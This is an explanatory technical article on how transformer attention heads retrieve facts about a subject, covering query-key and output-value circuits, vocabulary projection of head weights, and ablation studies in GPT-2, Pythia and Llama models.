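# How attention heads extract facts about a subject: query-key and output-value analysis

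## Factual recall and the two halves of an attention head

In language model research, factual recall means completing a sentence with a fact the model learned in training. For example, a model that reads "The Colosseum is in the country of" should continue with "Italy". Such sentences suit mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks, because each has one short answer and splits cleanly into a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (is in the country of) and an attribute (Italy).

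Much of the research on factual recall concerns attention heads, which carry information from one position in the prompt to another. A head has two halves with separate weights. Its query-key (QK) circuit scores how strongly one position attends to another, and its output-value (OV) circuit is a linear map from what the head reads at the attended position to what it writes at the attending one. This split lets researchers study why a head attends to "Colosseum" separately from what it writes as a result.

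### From prompt to prediction

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 cuts the name "Pietro Mennea" into four: Piet, ro, Men, nea. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, and that vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer then adds two updates to it:

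$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $i$ is the position and $\ell$ the layer. The term $a$ comes from that layer's attention heads, and $m$ comes from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, and a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model therefore builds the same vector at "Colosseum" whether the sentence goes on to ask for the country, the city or the date.

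After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position, the token "of", and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). This gives one score per token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) ran the Colosseum prompt, with "Fact:" in front of it, through Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. "Italy" had the highest logit. "Albania", a country with no connection to the monument, came second, and "Rome", which fits the monument but doesn't answer the question, came third. To rank "Italy" above both, the model has to use both the subject and the relation.

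*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of how this happens, in three steps. First, early MLP layers add facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token, producing an enriched subject representation. Information about the relation then reaches the final position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers attend from the final position to the enriched subject and extract the attribute from it. Geva and colleagues inferred this order by blocking attention at chosen layers and observing how much the prediction worsened. They based the claim about extraction on how often an attention update had the eventual answer as its top token. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), with about 1,200 queries for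 each. They kept only queries that the model answered correctly, so their account does not cover how recall fails.

### One head, two circuits

Take a single head in a single layer, and let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$ as the head receives it, written as a row vector. The head has four weight matrices: $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which shrink a vector from $d$ numbers to $d_h$, and $W_O$, which expands it back. The head dimension $d_h$ is often 64 or 128, far smaller than $d$. From the final position $N$, the head gives each position $j$ the score

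$$s_{N,j} = \frac{(x_N W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

A softmax over all positions up to $N$ turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{N,j}$, which are positive and add up to one. The head's output at the final position is then

$$h_N = \sum_{j \le N} \alpha_{N,j}\; x_j W_V W_O$$

In the score, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only as the product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, and in the output $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear only as $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic introduced this regrouping in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They write vectors as columns, so their products run in the opposite order, $W_O W_V$ and $W_Q^{\top} W_K$. They also showed that the heads of a layer, which most code joins together before a single output multiplication, are equivalent to independent heads whose outputs add. Their experiments used toy models with at most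 two layers and no MLPs, but the algebra of a head also holds for larger models with MLPs, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a recent survey, still presents heads in the same form. The result is harder to interpret in GPT-2, where $x_j$ is the embedding of a token plus the output of every layer below, than in a one-layer toy model, where $x_j$ is just the embedding.

Each term of the sum is a vector, $x_j W_{OV}$, multiplied by a number, $\alpha_{N,j}$. The number depends on the score, while the vector depends only on the attended position and the OV weights. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.3 on "Colosseum", and $x_j W_{OV}$ points towards "Italy" and, somewhat less, towards "Rome". Doubling the weight to 0.6 doubles how much the head writes of both, and no change in the score can make it write "Italy" without "Rome".

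The attention weights add up to one, so more attention to the subject means less to everything else. This can shift the direction of the head's total output even though each term's direction stays the same. The separation also holds only for fixed residual streams, because a change in an early layer alters $x_j$, which feeds both the key and the value. Elhage and colleagues justify analyzing the two halves separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every attention weight, and the second holds those weights fixed, which makes each head's output a linear function of its inputs.

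The split has a price, and they found it in their toy models. A head that attends to "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The attention weight depends on the pair "keep" and "in", the written content depends on "keep" alone, and no term ties all three words together. Factual recall runs into the same limit. In the Colosseum prompt the subject comes before the relation, so the enriched vector at "Colosseum" contains nothing about countries having been asked for. Within one head, then, the relation can influence what arrives from the subject only by turning the attention weight up or down. To favour "Italy" over "Rome" the model must either bring in different heads with different OV maps, or add contributions from elsewhere that favour countries in general. (A prompt that puts the relation first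 escapes the restriction, since the subject's vector could then already reflect it.)

### Reading a component and testing it

The vectors inside a model have no labels. Vocabulary projection supplies some by treating an internal vector $v$ as though it were the model's final output:

$$\text{logits}(v) = v\,W_U$$

The tokens with the highest values are the ones that $v$ promotes. When Geva and colleagues applied this projection to GPT-J's representation of "Joe Montana" at layer 22, the top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". They caution that the projection only approximates what a vector encodes, and is less accurate in early layers. This is expected, because the unembedding has to fit the last layer's output, and earlier layers need not use the same directions.

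Direct logit attribution applies the idea to one component's share of the actual prediction. Let $c$ be the output of a head or an MLP at the final position, $\sigma$ the scale by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream on that prompt, and $w_t$ the unembedding column for token $t$, with the fixed parts of the normalisation multiplied in. The component's contribution to the logit of $t$ is

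$$\mathrm{DLA}_t(c) = \frac{c\, w_t}{\sigma}$$

A head's output is a sum over positions, so its attribution can also be split by position. This shows how much of the head's contribution to "Italy" came from the subject tokens and how much from the relation tokens. Chughtai and colleagues introduced this finer attribution for factual recall.

Attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output. A head that only feeds a later head can have almost no direct attribution and still be indispensable, so researchers also intervene on the model. Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, or with an average over other prompts, and measures the change in the prediction. Attention knockout sets the attention scores between chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so that no information passes directly between those positions in the chosen layers. Path patching replaces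 a component's output with its output on a different prompt, but only along one chosen path to a later component or to the logits.

The main evidence for the enrichment step is an ablation. Geva and colleagues collected the uncommon words in Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, then measured what share of the top 50 tokens in the projected subject representation were among them. In GPT-2 the share approached one half in the upper layers. They then zeroed the updates to the subject's last token over ten consecutive layers. Zeroing the early MLP updates cut the share at layer 40 by about 88 per cent on average, while zeroing the attention updates cut it by less than 30 per cent. The gap is wide enough to identify the MLPs as the main source of enrichment, but the measure relies on vocabulary projection, so it would miss a fact stored in directions that the unembedding does not pick up.

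### What changes in current models

The formulas above leave out how a model keeps track of word order, and for the QK half this matters. *Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation* (2025) describes rotary position embedding as the mainstream method, with Llama and Qwen as its examples. A rotary model turns each query and each key through angles proportional to its position, and when the two meet in the score only the difference remains:

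$$s_{N,j} = \frac{(x_N W_Q)\,R_{N-j}\,(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The rotation $R_{N-j}$ depends on the distance between the positions. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) states more generally that the bilinear part of standard attention ignores position, while in rotary attention that part carries all the positional information. A rotary head therefore has a separate QK matrix for each distance, $W_Q R_{N-j} W_K^{\top}$. Multiplying out plain $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ gives the matrix for distance zero, where a token attends to itself, rather than the one that applies when "of" attends back to "Colosseum".

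Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, fix this problem by moving the rotation, and any bias terms, out of the matrix and into the residual-stream vectors on either side of it. They prove that under mild full-rank assumptions one matrix per head then gives the correct scores, and they use this result to trace circuits in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The dependence on distance is now in the vectors, so anyone interpreting them has to account for it. The OV half needs no such change, because the rotation acts only on queries and keys.

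Grouped-query attention changes both halves of a head, because several query heads share one set of key and value matrices. In older models such as GPT-2, every head has its own. Recent families that share them include Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, which *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) examines. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports the head counts for two vision-language models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 query heads per layer and 4 key-value pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3 has 32 and 8. In the Qwen model, each group of seven heads therefore takes the same value vector from "Colosseum". The heads can still differ in how much weight they give it, through $W_Q$, and in the direction in which they write it, through $W_O$. Finding a mapping from Colosseum to Italy in three heads of one group is thus weaker evidence of three separate stores than it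 would be in GPT-2. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) claims that this sharing makes circuits more tractable in large models. Sharing does leave fewer value matrices to inspect, but each one still feeds several output maps.

Normalisation is an older problem that also affects GPT-2. Before each sublayer and before the unembedding, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. (A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction.) Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division is a fixed operation, which one can fold into the neighbouring weight matrices. At a head's input, the division barely affects the analysis because it uses one number per position, which changes the length of $x_j$ but not its direction. The division causes more difficulty at the output, where all components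 at the final position share a single $\sigma$, so removing one component changes the contribution of every other.

The usual approach is to freeze $\sigma$ at its value from the original run, as the formula for direct logit attribution does. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error. For every head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, they compared the attribution to the correct next token with the true direct effect, which they obtained by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the normalisation. The average discrepancy was 49 per cent of the average effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 30 to 66. It was zero in a version of the model they fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation and 58 per cent in a control they fine-tuned with the normalisation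 left in, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement.

The error was measured on ordinary text and could be larger or smaller on short factual prompts. The frozen $\sigma$ divides every token's value by the same amount, so it affects the estimated fraction of the "Italy" logit that a head supplies, but not whether the head's attribution ranks "Italy" above "Albania".

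## Reading subject-to-attribute mappings from a head's weights

A head's OV matrix, $W_V W_O$, is the same for every prompt. If a head has learned to link "iPod" to "Apple", the link should be in this matrix, and a researcher could look for it without running the model. But the raw matrix can't be read directly, because its rows and columns correspond to directions in the residual stream, not words.

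Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, put words on both sides of it. They multiply the OV matrix by the embedding matrix on the left and the unembedding matrix on the right, which gives a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$G = W_E\,W_V W_O\,W_U$$

Here $W_E$ has one row per token and $W_U$ one column per token. The entry $G_{s,t}$ is the amount the head adds to the logit of $t$, per unit of attention, when the vector at the attended position is the plain embedding of $s$. The formula leaves out biases and normalisation. Sorting the "iPod" row of $G$ shows what the head does with "iPod". GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so $W_U$ is $W_E$ transposed, and Dar and colleagues write the formula that way. Elhage and colleagues had suggested the version above for models with separate matrices.

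### A small example

Suppose a model has three tokens with embeddings of two numbers each: (1, 0) for "Colosseum", (0, 1) for "Italy" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Rome". The same vectors serve for the output. The head has $d_h = 1$, so $W_V$ is a single column and $W_O$ a single row:

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V W_O = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

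This head takes the first number of the token vector it attends to, doubles it, and adds the result to the second number at the final position. It writes (0, 2) when it attends to "Colosseum". The first row of $G$ contains the dot products of (0, 2) with the three token vectors, which are 0, 2 and 1.6.

| Attended token | Colosseum | Italy | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
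| Rome | 0 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

The highest value in the "Colosseum" row belongs to "Italy", so the head maps Colosseum to Italy. The "Rome" row is the "Colosseum" row multiplied by 0.6. All the rows are multiples of a single pattern because everything this head moves passes through one number. A real head can combine more patterns, but the number is still limited. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that an OV matrix has a rank of only $d_h$. In GPT-2, $d_h$ is 64, so each of the roughly 50,000 rows of $G$ is a mixture of the same 64 patterns. This means one head can't hold 50,000 unrelated facts, and tokens with similar embeddings get similar rows.

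### Why the matrix should mean anything in a deep model

In a one-layer model without MLPs, $G$ describes the head exactly. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses this matrix to analyse the heads of small attention-only models. In GPT-2, a head receives more than plain embeddings, so interpreting it through $G$ needs further justification.

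Dar and colleagues argue from a change of coordinates. Let $x$ be the residual stream at some layer, and let $W'$ be a matrix that undoes the unembedding, so that $W_U W' = I$. Then $x = (xW_U)W'$, and the head's output in vocabulary terms is

$$x\,W_V W_O\,W_U = (x W_U)\,\big(W'\,W_V W_O\,W_U\big)$$

The first bracket is the vocabulary projection of $x$. The second is a matrix that maps one set of token scores to another. If the projection of $x$ is meaningful, this matrix should also be meaningful, at any layer.

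Strictly, $W'$ has to be a true inverse, such as the pseudo-inverse, but Dar and colleagues use the transpose of the embedding matrix. People can only read the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and those top tokens represented the whole vector badly with the pseudo-inverse but tolerably well with the transpose in GPT-2 Medium. Dar and colleagues also give a simpler justification, that $G_{s,t}$ measures how similar the head's output for token $s$ is to token $t$. The matrix researchers read is therefore an approximation, chosen partly because it gives readable lists.

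The direct evidence for attention heads in that paper is thin. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, and Dar and colleagues picked out a few by hand and listed the 50 highest-scoring pairs for each. The pairs fell into recognisable groups, such as word parts, gender, geography and parts of speech. This shows that some heads are readable, but not how many. A comparison of two BERT models (an older kind of language model), trained from different random starting points, better supports the general idea. When Dar and colleagues projected the parameters of both models into the vocabulary, each layer of one tended to match the same layer of the other. Without the projection, the matching looked random. The vocabulary therefore seems to work as a shared coordinate system, but the comparison doesn't show how much of a particular head it captures.

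*Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) uses a variant that splits the OV matrix into its singular vectors, the main directions along which the matrix acts, and reads those as tokens. It applies this to heads that earlier work had linked to factual answers, two in the smallest GPT-2 and three in Pythia-6.9B. The resulting lists show which tokens a head handles, but they don't pair inputs with outputs, so they can't by themselves establish a claim such as "this head maps iPod to Apple".

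### The search in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues used $G$ to look for individual facts. They started from extraction events, the layers at which the attention update at the final position has the model's eventual answer as its top token. For each event, they checked whether the answer was among the ten highest entries in any row of $G$ for the subject's tokens. Some head passed this check in 30.2 per cent of the events in GPT-2 XL (the 1.5-billion-parameter model) and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J. The GPT-2 XL matches came from 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. These percentages count events, and one query can produce several, so they don't measure the share of facts that could be recovered from the weights.

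Their examples show what a match looks like. For the subject "iPod Classic", the "iPod" row of head (37,3), meaning head 3 in layer 37, has "Apple" near the top together with "Macintosh" and "MacBook", but also "Beck" and "Philipp". For "Barry Zito", an American baseball player, the match is in the row for "ito", the last piece of his surname. Head (33,13) maps it to "MLB", "infield" and "pitcher", but also to "Bethesda" and "RPGs". For "Philippus van Limborch", the match is in the row for "van", which head (44,16) maps to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". This mapping reflects a real pattern in Dutch surnames, but it would be the same for any "van", even in the name of someone born in Antwerp or Ohio.

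Seven heads in GPT-2 XL each extracted the attribute for at least 10 per cent of queries. For these heads, Geva and colleagues examined the highest-scoring pairs in the whole matrix, not just the rows for particular subjects. They found hundreds of factual associations per head and called the heads "knowledge hubs". Head (43,25) links Saskatchewan to Alberta and "Canadian", Chicago to Illinois, and the Blackhawks to Chicago. Head (36,20) links "Korean" to Seoul, "Norwegian" to Oslo and Dublin to "Irish". Head (31,9) mostly links pieces of names to attributes, such as "oglu" to "Turkish", "Hiro" to "Japanese" and "stadt" to Germany.

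These lists look more like links between groups of related words than stores of facts, which is roughly what one would expect from a matrix of rank 64. Head (36,20) also links "Vietnamese" to "Thai", and head (31,9) links "Sven" to "Norwegian" and "Danish" as well as "Swedish". The relations are mixed too, since the same head links nationalities to capitals and capitals to nationalities. A head like this can supply a set of plausible answers about a place, but something else has to select the one that fits the prompt.

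### How many matches would chance produce?

Whether 30.2 per cent is a high figure depends on how many heads the search covered. Geva and colleagues write only that "there is a head" with the mapping. They do not say whether they searched the heads of the extracting layer or every head in the model. The readme for their code doesn't settle this either. The notebook sections it lists cover the other experiments, and it refers readers to the code of Dar and colleagues for the parameters of attention heads.

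The difference is large. Suppose each top-10 list were a uniformly random draw from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and the subject had three tokens. With $H$ heads in the search, the chance that the answer turns up in at least one list is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{50{,}257}\right)^{3H}$$

GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer and 1,200 in all, which gives about 1.5 per cent for the heads of one layer and about 51 per cent for all heads. Longer names raise both values, to about 2.5 and 70 per cent with five subject tokens. These values are calculated, not measured, and Geva and colleagues report no such baseline.

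The observed rate is about twenty times what random lists would give if the search covered one layer at a time, but well below the random rate if it covered the whole model. Real heads could still produce a rate that low by chance, because many of them promote the same tokens, and 3,600 overlapping lists cover far fewer words than 3,600 independent ones. But chance matches should have turned up in early and late layers alike, and most came from layers 24 to 45. So the matches don't look random on either reading, but the effect is very large on the first and of unknown size on the second.

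Random lists are also too easy a comparison. Many of the answers in such datasets are countries, cities and languages, and some heads promote such words for a wide range of inputs. A head with "France" in every top-10 list would score a match for every subject whose answer is "France", even if its weights encoded nothing specific to those subjects. A fairer control would keep the heads and swap the subjects, counting how often the answer for one subject appears in the rows of another subject with the same relation. Geva and colleagues did not run this control, so part of the 30.2 per cent could come from heads that promote common answers regardless of the subject.

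### Plain embeddings and long names

The subject enters $G$ as a plain embedding, while a head in layer 37 receives the enriched subject representation. Geva and colleagues point out this difference, and two of their experiments suggest how large it is. The first measured enrichment as the share of subject-related words among a vector's top 50 tokens. In GPT-2, the enriched representation in the upper layers scored close to 50 per cent, compared with an average of 19.3 per cent for the best token embedding of each subject and 4.1 per cent for the mean of the subject's token embeddings. In GPT-J, the two embedding figures were 28.6 and 11.5 per cent. In the second experiment, they fed the subject's early-layer vectors into later attention layers of the running model, and the extraction rate dropped by up to 50 per cent, so the heads do use what the early layers add.

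This can mislead. In the small example, suppose the early MLPs have added 3 to the second number at "Colosseum", making the vector (1, 3). A head that reads the second number receives 3. From the embedding (1, 0) it would receive 0, so its "Colosseum" row in $G$ is all zeros and a search of the weights would miss it. A head can also have the right mapping in $G$ but contribute little in practice, because the original embedding is a small part of the vector by that layer or because the head attends somewhere else.

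Names that span several tokens are harder to handle because $G$ has no row for them. None of the four rows for the pieces of "Pietro Mennea" can be specific to the Italian sprinter, since the row for "Men", for example, is shared by every word that starts with that piece. Early layers combine the pieces into a representation of the person at the last token of the name, and a method that never runs the model can't capture that step. Geva and colleagues instead accepted a match in the row of any piece. For van Limborch, this gives a match between "van" and Amsterdam. The model may well arrive at its guess that way, but the match isn't evidence of what the model has stored about van Limborch. The method works best when the subject is a single common token with a strong association of its own, such as "iPod".

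### Scoring heads by relation

Elhelo and Geva return to the method in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), with a question that suits it better. Elhelo and Geva don't ask whether any head contains one fact. They ask how much of a whole relation a given head contains. They collect pairs of single tokens for a relation $R$, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo) for country to capital, and score the head by the share of pairs it gets right:

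$$\phi_R(G) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \in \text{top-}k(G_s)\,\big]$$

$D_R$ is the set of pairs, and $G_s$ is the row for token $s$. For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in Llama-3.1, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for each concept. A head counts as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15 per cent. Elhelo and Geva also score each head on the negative of its rows, which identifies heads that suppress the correct answer. They call the framework MAPS and apply it to 20 relations (factual, linguistic, algorithmic and translation) in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama-3.1 models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters.

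To address the embedding problem, they pass each token's embedding through the model's first MLP before applying the head. This is the first step of enrichment, and it needs no prompt. They do this in every model except Llama-3.1 70B, where the results were better without it.

Scoring a head on a whole relation rules out most chance matches. Among 1,200 heads, one match is likely to occur by chance, but several matches for the same relation in the same head are unlikely. Elhelo and Geva checked this by replacing the OV matrices with random ones that had the same average and spread. In five of the models, none of the random matrices passed the threshold. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 real heads.

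That control does not rule out a head that promotes the same capitals for every country. GPT-2's vocabulary has 43 usable country–capital pairs, so a head that always promoted the same ten capitals would score 0.23, well above the threshold. In Llama-3.1, with 45 pairs and 25 places on each list, such a head could score 0.56. The best country-to-capital heads in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1 70B score 0.98 and 0.87, which is too high for a fixed list. The best one in Llama-3.1 8B scores 0.49, which a fixed list could reach.

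#### Do the scores match what the heads do?

For the first test, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England", projected each head's output at the last token into the vocabulary, and checked whether "London" was near the top. They then correlated the heads' scores on this test with their scores from the weights, across all heads. For country to capital, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.91 in the five models with published results. Correlations for other factual relations were lower in Llama-3.1 8B, at 0.49 for product to company and 0.45 for occupation to workplace. Elhelo and Geva observe that some of the low correlations are for relations that no head implements well. Consistent with this, the best product-to-company head in that model scores only 0.18.

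In these prompts the country is the last token, so the head reads from the position it writes to. The test therefore supports the OV half of the account, but it doesn't show that the same head would attend to the country from the end of a question. That depends on the QK half, because the weights in $G$ only determine what a head will write if it attends to a token. A head's behaviour on a prompt can therefore differ greatly from what its OV weights suggest. In GPT-2 Small, head 8.11 copies 88 per cent of names when judged by its weights, but it copied 23 per cent on the "document about" prompt and 92 per cent on a prompt with a list of repeated names.

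The causal test does involve attention to earlier tokens. Elhelo and Geva ranked heads by their score for a relation, set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero at the last token of a prompt such as "The capital of France is", and measured how often the model still answered correctly. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of other heads, chosen at random. The table gives their results for the three factual relations closest to the Colosseum case.

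| Model | Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Country to capital | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | Country to language | 148 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 XL | Product to company | 73 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B | Country to language | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
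| Llama-3.1 8B | Country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Country to language | 30 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Product to company | 12 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Product to company | 59 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The result for capitals is impressive in every model. Removing a few dozen heads that Elhelo and Geva chose from the weights alone eliminated GPT-2 XL's ability to recall capitals, while removing random heads had almost no effect. The damage was also fairly specific to capitals. In Pythia 12B, accuracy on control tasks, which used other relations, was 0.89 before the capital heads were removed and 0.90 after.

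The method looks less effective on newer models, though. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing 133 heads for country to language reduced accuracy by six points, and removing 59 for product to company reduced it by three. Either the model has other routes to these facts, or the heads that matter respond to features of the enriched subject that plain embeddings don't contain. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. "iPod" to "Apple" is a product-to-company fact, and removing the heads for that relation made little difference in either Llama model.

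Two details of the test limit what it shows, even for capitals. The test removes every head with a score above zero, which is more heads than pass the threshold (75 versus 31 in Pythia 12B). Also, "The capital of France is" puts the relation before the subject, so the vector at "France" can already reflect the relation, unlike the vector at "Colosseum" in the usual prompt, where the relation comes later.

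#### From single tokens to longer names

Elhelo and Geva also tested whether their scores carry over to multi-token subjects. They kept the scores from single-token pairs and compared them with head outputs on longer subjects, for up to 11 relations in GPT-2 XL and the two Pythia models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation stayed within 0.05 of the single-token value or rose above it, and in the rest it fell by at most 0.13. For country to capital in GPT-2 XL, with attention restricted to the subject's last token, the correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.97.

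This is consistent with the "Pietro Mennea" problem. Countries with single-token names are enough to identify a head that maps countries to capitals, and the early layers evidently convert longer country names into a form that the same head can use. The weights still don't show which capital belongs to a particular long name. The scores describe what a head does with a class of subjects, and computing them requires some single-token members of that class, which footballers or obscure monuments may not have.

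#### What else the scores turned up

Each relation involves more heads than earlier circuit studies suggested. In GPT-2 Medium, Elhelo and Geva recovered all the heads that previous work had linked to capital cities and found 15 more. For the country-to-capital relation, GPT-2 XL has 60 heads above the threshold and 19 that suppress the capital, while Llama-3.1 70B has 26 above the threshold and 10 that suppress it. A search for the attribute among the ten highest-ranked tokens, like the one in the 2023 study, would miss the suppressing heads.

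Among the heads that implemented at least one relation, 38 per cent in GPT-2 XL implemented relations from more than one of the four categories, compared with 11 per cent in Llama-3.1 70B. In the Llama models, heads that share key and value matrices often implemented the same relation.

A fixed list of relations can't reveal functions that aren't on it, so Elhelo and Geva also started from the heads. For each head, they took the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix stretches most relative to their original length, listed the top five outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. Some of these patterns are factual: head 15.3 in Pythia 6.9B maps "Roosevelt" and "FDR" to years around 1940, and "Napoleon" to 1800. In 80 per cent of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there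 was a pattern. Most of its errors were patterns that the judges could not see, so 62 per cent is probably somewhat too high.

The choice of tokens matters a good deal. Dar and colleagues took the highest entries of the whole matrix, which favours tokens with long embedding vectors. In GPT-2 XL, the average overlap between the highest entries and the most-stretched ones was about 1 per cent. The lists for the "knowledge hub" heads also came from the highest entries, so they may not be representative of what those heads do.

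### Newer work on head weights

Researchers have since disagreed about whether projecting onto the vocabulary is the right way to interpret the OV circuit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* still lists vocabulary projection as a general tool for heads, neurons and residual streams, assuming that the unembedding can decode all of them. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque half of a head, because nothing in ordinary training makes the coordinates of a value vector correspond to anything a person could name. It proposes building models whose coordinates do, but this doesn't help with existing models. The capital heads also show that the OV circuit is not always opaque.

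Other work compares the weights of different heads directly, without using tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) measures how closely the heads' subspaces align. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* measures the overlap between the parts of the residual stream that different heads read from and write to. It finds a weak tendency for heads to read from distinct parts and write to slightly less distinct ones. Such comparisons avoid the errors of plain embeddings, but they can't show that a head links a product to its maker.

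*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks weight matrices into components and links each one to features in the activations of the running model. Its worked example is the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to choose between two names already in a sentence. In that circuit, it traces how one head's OV matrix moves information from the token "John" to the next token, "went". Because the features come from activations and not from the vocabulary, a component can respond to information that early layers added at a position, which a row of $G$ cannot show.

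## Applying a head's output-value map to the subject representation

A researcher who is willing to run the model doesn't have to feed the head a plain embedding. The model processes "The Colosseum", and the researcher saves the residual stream at the subject's last token as the head's layer receives it. Multiplying this vector by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding gives a score for every token:

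$$r_h(s) = \frac{\hat{x}_s\,W_V W_O\,W_U}{\sigma}$$

Here $\hat{x}_s$ is the enriched subject representation after the normalisation at the head's input, and $\sigma$ is the scale of the final normalisation. The scores are the head's direct logit attribution from one position, with the attention weight set to 1. The real weight only rescales them, so researchers can identify the highest-scoring tokens without knowing the weight.

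This method includes what the early layers have added to the subject, so it can reveal mappings that a search of $G$ would miss. It also handles long names more easily, because the vector at the last token of "Pietro Mennea" can already combine all four tokens. However, it covers only the subjects run through the model, while $G$ covers the whole vocabulary at once.

### A linear probe without training

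Researchers often study a model's internal vectors with a linear probe, a classifier that has one weight vector per class and picks the class whose weight vector has the largest dot product with the internal vector. Normally they collect labelled examples, such as athletes and their sports, and adjust the weights until the probe classifies them correctly. The trained probe may rely on a pattern in the internal vector that the model never uses.

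The OV reading has the same form as a probe. Its weight vector for token $t$ is

$$p_{h,t} = W_V W_O\,w_t$$

and the score is the dot product of $\hat{x}_s$ with $p_{h,t}$. Every number in $p_{h,t}$ comes from the model's own weights, so there is nothing to train. One head contains a probe for each token in the vocabulary, but all of them see the subject through the same $d_h$ numbers. Chughtai and colleagues point to this low rank to explain why a head specialises in one category of attributes, which need not match any relation that a person would name.

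### Seven heads in Pythia-2.8B

Chughtai and colleagues applied seven heads of Pythia-2.8B to eight subjects in this way. They chose heads whose contribution to the correct answer came mainly from the subject tokens, for relations about sports, countries and universities. The table shows some of the top tokens for five of these heads. L22H17 means head 17 in layer 22, and a dash means no token passed their 1 per cent cut-off.

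| Subject | L16H20 | L21H9 | L22H17 | L17H2 | L16H12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball, NBA | basketball, shooting | basketball, NBA | USA, Chicago | – |
| David Beckham | soccer, FIFA, MLS | soccer, football | – | London, UK, England | – |
| Roger Federer | singles, ATP, tennis | tennis | court, final, serve | Switzerland, Swiss | Swiss |
| Stephen Hawking | – | – | – | England, Britain | – |
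| Niels Bohr | – | energies, ATP | – | – | Swedish, Sweden, Danish |
| The Colosseum | – | fight | – | Italy, Rome, Roman | Italy, Rome, Milan |
| The Taj Mahal | – | – | – | India, Indian | – |
| The Eiffel Tower | – | – | – | Paris, France, London | France, Paris |

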